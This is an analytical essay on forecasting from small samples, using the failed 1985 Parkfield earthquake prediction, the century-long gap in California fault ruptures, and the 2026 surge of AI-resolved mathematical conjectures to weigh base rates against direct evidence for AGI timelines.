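Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI against its arrival date, but the outcomes of some forecasts from similarly sparse records are known. Seismologists used five intervals between earthquakes at Parkfield, California, to estimate a 95% chance that the next one would occur by 1993, but it occurred in 2004. Trench records from across the state imply a rupture at one site or another every few decades, but none of the sites ruptured for a century. Famous mathematical conjectures typically stayed open for about a century until 2026, when AI systems began resolving them by the dozen.

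### The 1985 forecast for Parkfield

Parkfield is a settlement on the San Andreas Fault, between a section that creeps steadily and one that has been locked since 1857. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 21.9 years apart. The last two had the same epicenter and magnitude, and a magnitude 5.1 foreshock came 17 minutes before each.

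Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, interpreted all of these earthquakes as repeats of one "characteristic" earthquake. They could not use the time-predictable model, which Japan's government later applied to the Nankai Trough, because it implied similar waits after earthquakes with similar slip. The earthquakes of 1922, 1934 and 1966 seemed to have released similar amounts of slip, but the waits between them were 12 and 32 years.

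They treated 1934 as an exception. That earthquake came about a decade early, but the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 are almost exactly two average intervals, as if it had not disturbed the schedule. In their model, the load on the fault grows steadily and the fault must break when the load reaches a fixed limit, so an earthquake cannot come late. It can occasionally come early if a foreshock sets it off before the load reaches that limit, and a foreshock of magnitude 5.0 had struck 55 hours before the main earthquake in 1934.

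Bakun and Lindh numbered the six earthquakes in order, left out the fifth, and fitted a straight line to the dates of the others:

date = 1836.2 + 21.7 × number.

The forecast date for the seventh earthquake was the start of 1988, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2 years either way. The conclusion was that the earthquake should come before 1993. It came on September 28, 2004, with a magnitude of 6.0, more than 11 years after the interval ended.

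### How one omitted earthquake narrowed the range

Repeating the calculation with 1934 included gives a date of 1983, plus or minus 17 years. Leaving out 1934, one of six dates, cut the margin of error by more than two-thirds and moved the expected date from two years before Bakun and Lindh published to three years after.

The straight line also makes the forecast look more precise than it is because the errors in the dates are not independent. If one interval is unusually long, every later earthquake is late too. Treating the five intervals as a small sample from a bell curve avoids this problem and gives a next interval of 21.9 years, plus or minus 21.8. That range includes 2004, but it runs from 1966 to 2010.

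In a note at the end of their paper, Bakun and Lindh called the significance of the 95% interval "extremely limited" because the sample was so small. They also gave a 67% probability of an earthquake by the spring of 1993 from a different analysis, and 31% from a Poisson process. The 67% is close to the 66% given by an ordinary renewal model, a Brownian model with the mean and aperiodicity of the five intervals between earthquakes.

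Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, called the explanation of 1934 ad hoc. He thought a less contrived forecast would have been about 60% (±20 points) for the eight years from 1985, and he gave 30% (±15 points) for the last three of those years.

| Forecast made or proposed | Earthquake by 1993 | No earthquake by 1993 |
|---|---|---|
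| Bakun and Lindh, leaving out 1934 | 95% | 5% |
| Bakun and Lindh's note | 67% | 33% |
| Savage | 60% | 40% |
| Poisson process | 31% | 69% |

The absence of a Parkfield earthquake by 1993 was about 14 times as likely under the Poisson forecast as under the 95% forecast, and 8 times as likely under Savage's forecast as under the 95% forecast. But it was only twice as likely under the Poisson forecast as under the 67% forecast. Parkfield is therefore good evidence against the special treatment of the 1934 earthquake but weak evidence against renewal models in general. The time-invariant Laplace rule, using only the 18½ years since 1966, would also have given 31%. The match is partly luck, because the wait by 1985 happened to be close to the average interval between earthquakes.

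Savage also criticized the official forecasts for other parts of the San Andreas. For many segments, the average interval between earthquakes was so uncertain that he considered the 30-year probabilities virtually meaningless. The exceptions were segments where the forecasters saw little chance of an earthquake soon, such as the North Coast segment, which they gave a 5% chance of rupturing before 2049. He argued that the same reasoning would have given the southern Santa Cruz Mountains segment, which ruptured in October 1989, only a 5% chance of rupturing before mid-1993.

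### Whether Parkfield was regular at all

The 2004 earthquake also changed the record for the next forecast. González, Gómez and Pacheco, in *Updating Seismic Hazard at Parkfield*, calculate that it raised the mean interval to 24.6 years and the aperiodicity from about 0.33 to 0.38. They fitted five renewal models to the six intervals and could not pick a best one. For about 2030, one mean interval after the 2004 earthquake, all five models give an annual chance of another earthquake between 8.5% and 10%.

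An aperiodicity of 0.38 is still far from the Poisson value of 1. A Brownian model fits the six intervals about 50 times as well as a Poisson process with the same mean, although it has an extra adjustable parameter. If the list of Parkfield earthquakes is sound, they still look more regular than would be expected by chance.

Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, doubt that the pattern behind the 1985 prediction is sound, because people may have chosen the earthquakes to fit it. They judge that the 2004 earthquake came too late to match the prediction and also differed from it in character. For example, it broke the fault from southeast to northwest, while Bakun and Lindh had described a rupture running the other way. Jackson and Kagan think a simple null hypothesis gave enough reason to expect an earthquake like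 the one in 2004.

Kagan, Jackson and Geller (2012), in *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884*, add that a California seismic network had recorded only two of the six original earthquakes. Published descriptions of the characteristic earthquake agreed only that it was on the San Andreas, near Parkfield and of about magnitude 6. Almost any earthquake between magnitude 5.5 and 7.5 that broke more than 20 km of fault would have matched at least one of these descriptions. A recurring characteristic earthquake should also produce a surplus at magnitude 6, but Kagan and colleagues found none among all the earthquakes that instruments had measured in the area from 1967 to 2005. The sizes followed the usual pattern, in which larger earthquakes are steadily rarer.

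This criticism is strong against the claim that the same earthquake repeats, but weaker on timing, because 38 years is less than two average intervals and is hardly long enough to show whether there was a surplus. Even so, a forecaster who chooses past cases after seeing them will tend to find more regularity than there is. Restarting the count for AGI in 2012 carries a similar risk.

### What the Parkfield experiment achieved

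The forecast was also the basis for an experiment. An irrigation pipeline across the fault had broken nine hours before the 1966 earthquake, and Bakun and Lindh hoped that the fault might slip slightly before the next one. The team put strainmeters in boreholes and used a laser that could detect a change of about a millimeter over several kilometers.

Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, defend the project by pointing to what its instruments recorded. For the first time, a large earthquake had struck in the middle of a dense network designed to record it. The network picked up no obvious warning signs, and they conclude that reliable short-term prediction is still not achievable.

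This defense is fair, but it doesn't justify the 95% figure. A Poisson process with a mean of 21.9 years gives a 60% chance of at least one earthquake in 20 years, so Parkfield was a sensible place for the instruments on that forecast too. Choosing the site required a good estimate of where an earthquake was likely, but only a rough estimate of when. Some preparations for AGI are similar, because they would be nearly as useful if it came a decade later than expected.

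### California's missing ruptures

The Parkfield earthquake came 11 years late. Across California's trench sites, the discrepancy is larger and harder to explain. In *Where Have All the Paleoearthquakes Gone?*, Jackson (2014) added up the rates at 31 sites on 13 faults, all used in the state's official forecast, and got a total of about 0.1 ruptures a year. One earthquake can break the ground at several sites, so he allowed generously for double counting and reduced the rate to about 0.04 a year, or one earthquake every 25 years. Yet the latest rupture at any of these sites was in 1910.

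Under a Poisson process, the probability of 104 quiet years up to 2014 is

exp(−0.04 × 104) = exp(−4.16) = 1.6%.

A Poisson process is a fair model for so many faults combined, even if each one is regular. If the state as a whole were regular too, the gap would be even less likely.

Jackson considers three explanations. The first is extreme luck, which he rejects with 99% confidence. That is slightly stronger than the 1.6% implies, but a rate of 0.044 instead of 0.04 would justify it. The second is that the faults affect one another so that whole centuries are busy or quiet, but he saw no sign of this before 1910 or in any published model. The third is that geologists mistook other disturbances in the soil for large earthquakes. Seismographs would have prevented such mistakes from about 1910 on, which would explain why the ruptures stopped just as the instruments arrived.

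A moderate number of mistakes in the trench records would not explain the gap. For the gap to have even a 5% probability, the true rate would have to be below 0.029 earthquakes a year, so more than a quarter of the recorded earthquakes would have to be false. For a 10% probability, nearly half would have to be false.

Later work makes both luck and mistakes look less adequate as explanations for the California earthquake gap. In *The current unlikely earthquake hiatus at California's transform boundary paleoseismic sites*, Biasi and Scharer (2019) chose sections of fault that were unlikely to have broken together and looked for a similar gap in the past 1,000 years. Assuming a constant earthquake rate, they estimated the probability of the current 100-year gap at about 0.3%. The usual renewal models did not predict it either. Dating errors could account for a long quiet period at one or a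 few sites, but not at every site. According to Temblor's *Some California faults may have longer recurrence intervals than thought*, McPhillips revised recurrence intervals to account for doubtful and missed earthquakes and found that neither problem matters much in many applications.

The remaining explanation is some link between the faults. *Physical models for the California transform fault system rupture hiatus* (Biasi and Scharer, 2022) reviews several possibilities. In one, slow flow in the deeper rock connects distant faults, and ruptures pass along the plate boundary in a pulse. Something like this happened in Turkey in the twentieth century, when large earthquakes broke the North Anatolian Fault one after another from east to west. Another possibility is that California's flurry of large earthquakes between 1800 and 1918 may have released so much strain that the whole system went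 quiet. But researchers proposed these models after noticing the gap, so the models still need to be tested on other evidence.

The explanation for the gap determines whether it should raise or lower the forecast. If the long-run rates are right, a renewal model raises it. But a forecaster who in 2014 thought rates of 0.04 and 0.02 a year equally likely should now put 89% on the lower rate, which lowers the forecast. The gap has a 12.5% probability under the lower rate, eight times its probability under the higher one.

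The gap therefore supports part of the argument from elapsed time, that a long wait is evidence about the rate. It also shows a weakness in taking rates from past cases. Geologists had physical layers to examine and may still have miscounted. Someone who estimates AGI's rate from comparable technologies has to decide which past achievements were ambitious enough and when work on them began, and has no equivalent of a seismograph to correct the count. Jackson himself does not treat the quiet as a sign of safety. In a presentation that Temblor quotes, he says, "We don't need the compelling word 'overdue' to compel action."

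### How long mathematical conjectures used to stay open

Mathematics offers a much larger sample. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes an AI Impacts study of conjectures that Wikipedia mentioned in 2014. The researchers recorded when each conjecture was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved. They updated the list in 2020.

Averaging only the resolved conjectures would make the typical wait look too short, because the hardest ones are still open. The researchers instead used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics. For each age at which someone resolved a conjecture, it calculates what fraction of the conjectures still open on reaching that age stayed open past it. Multiplying these fractions up to a given age estimates the chance that a conjecture stays open beyond that age. A conjecture that is still open today counts up to its present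 age and then leaves the calculation.

The resulting curve is close to an exponential with a half-life of 117 years. This implies a constant hazard of ln 2/117, or 0.59% a year, about the same as the 1 in 170 that Davidson considered for AGI. By this measure, the resolution of conjectures behaved like a Poisson process, so a conjecture open for 200 years was about as likely to be resolved in the next year as a new one.

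Bergal warns of several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and a conjecture may become famous because it went unsolved for so long. There is also little data on the longest waits.

### The wave of 2026

At the old rate, each open conjecture had a 0.3% chance of being resolved in any six-month period, so the expected number of resolutions among 100 open conjectures was 0.3 per period.

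Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved in November with the company's AI, Claude.

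The old rate also fails on Binder's list, so its failure does not depend on AI Impacts' choice of conjectures. Binder's list had at most 31 resolutions in the 34 years before 2026, which implies fewer than 0.5 in six months. A Poisson process with an average of 0.5 would produce 32 resolutions less than once in 10⁴⁰ tries. If all 100 problems were open at the start of the six months, the new hazard is about 77% a year, about 130 times the old one.

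Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used a different list, Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems. She counted about three solutions a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. Her count increased fourfold, while the other increased a hundredfold, so the size of the change depends heavily on the list, but both counts rise sharply in the same year.

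An AI model was now working on the problems, which had not become any easier. In October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems after giving a model about 4,000. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. No human institution could have made thousands of serious attempts so cheaply. The 117-year half-life was based on how long human mathematicians took to resolve conjectures, and it gave no information about how long anything else would take.

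### Whether any clock would have caught it

Counting calendar years would have missed the change, because the exponential curve gives the same forecast for every six-month period, however long one waits. Counting researcher-years would have missed it too, because the number of human mathematicians did not suddenly multiply.

A forecast based directly on growth in computing power would have predicted the first AI solution to a famous problem far too early. If each unit of compute has the same unknown chance of producing that solution, growth of 4.4-fold a year gives a 77% chance every year. On Pagel's count, that forecast would have failed in each of the 11 years from 2015 to 2025. A model in which ability builds up to a threshold better describes the sequence of years with no solutions followed by a rush of them, but nobody knew where the threshold was.

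A constant-rate model would also have been slow to adjust to the wave, because the long record that made its old estimate seem reliable would keep the new one low. Pooling Binder's 32 recent resolutions with at most 31 from the previous 34 years gives about 1.8 a year. A forecaster using that average would expect about one resolution in the next six months, straight after seeing 32.

The best warning came from measurements of progress. Litt (2026) wrote in September, in *A beginning for mathematics*, that AI systems could not reliably add two numbers three years earlier, had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad a year earlier, and were now resolving major open questions. Litt found it hard to imagine the trend continuing for another year but expected it to. OpenAI released its 372 results about three weeks later.

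The results that followed surprised many experts, despite this trend. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens said he had thought one of the October results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his favorite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems. Extending the trend gave the right direction, but predicting 32 resolutions in six months would have taken unusual confidence.

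The wave is therefore a reason to give direct evidence more weight than base rates, at least when whoever or whatever does the work is changing. It counts against Davidson's use of mathematical conjectures as a reference class, though he already doubted that proving a conjecture was much like building AGI. It does not show that measured progress can be used to predict dates accurately.

### Whether mathematics is a special case

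Mathematical results are unusually easy to check. A computer can check whether a proof written in the language Lean is valid, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems chosen so that a program can verify any proposed solution. A company can therefore try thousands of open problems and discard the failures. Reinforcement learning also works better on mathematics than on much of what AGI must do.

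Proofs are much easier to check than to find, which is a good reason not to apply the new rate in mathematics to AGI. But this doesn't explain the change well by itself, because it was also true throughout the period when conjectures had a half-life of 117 years. The proof checker Lean has existed since 2013. Easy checking helps explain why the change came in mathematics before other kinds of research, but the models still had to find the proofs.

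Among the top 300 problems, Binder found that counterexamples, which are often the easiest kind of result to check, made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Pagel describes systems that propose a strategy, break a problem into smaller claims and abandon dead ends, much as a research team does.

The models still fail on most hard problems, which also limits what we can infer from the wave about general ability. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them. That is a low score for a system that some call AGI, although at the old rate human mathematicians would have needed about five years to resolve the same share.

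Resolved problems also used to come with an explanation that people could follow. Nobody has read all 17 million lines of the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Pagel reports Alpöge's estimate that a readable version would run past 250,000 pages. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but have yet to extract most of the ideas that explain why. Counting resolved problems therefore overstates how much of a mathematician's work AI had taken over by the end of 2026.

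### How much three cases can settle

People discuss Parkfield, the California gap and the 2026 results because each was a surprise. Forecasts that come true on time attract less attention, so a few famous failures are a poor guide to how often such forecasts fail.

Three cases would be too few to show which model is better, even if someone had picked them at random. At Parkfield, a standard renewal model gave about 67% and a Poisson process gave 31%, an unusually wide disagreement. If the two models disagreed that much in every case, it would take about 11 cases, on average, to favor the better one by 20 to 1, and 17 to favor it by 100 to 1. Kagan and colleagues say from experience that a decisive test usually needs 15 to 20 earthquakes.

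The Pacific forecasts that treated long-quiet zones as due for a large earthquake, including the 1979 forecast, have been tested on at least that scale. Kagan and colleagues report that they did worse than random forecasts from a Poisson model. This is better evidence than Parkfield against treating a long wait as a warning. But the forecasts also assumed that each zone has its own characteristic earthquake, so their failure is weaker evidence against a renewal model for a single fault with many dated ruptures.

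The 32 resolved problems are closer to a single case than to a large sample, because the same few models resolved most of them within months. The calculation that made 32 resolutions nearly impossible treated each problem as independent. A forecaster in 2025 who gave a 5% chance to AI suddenly becoming good at research mathematics would have forecast far better than one who used only the 117-year half-life. Even the 5% forecaster would have thought the change unlikely, and the fact that it happened would not show that 5% was too low.
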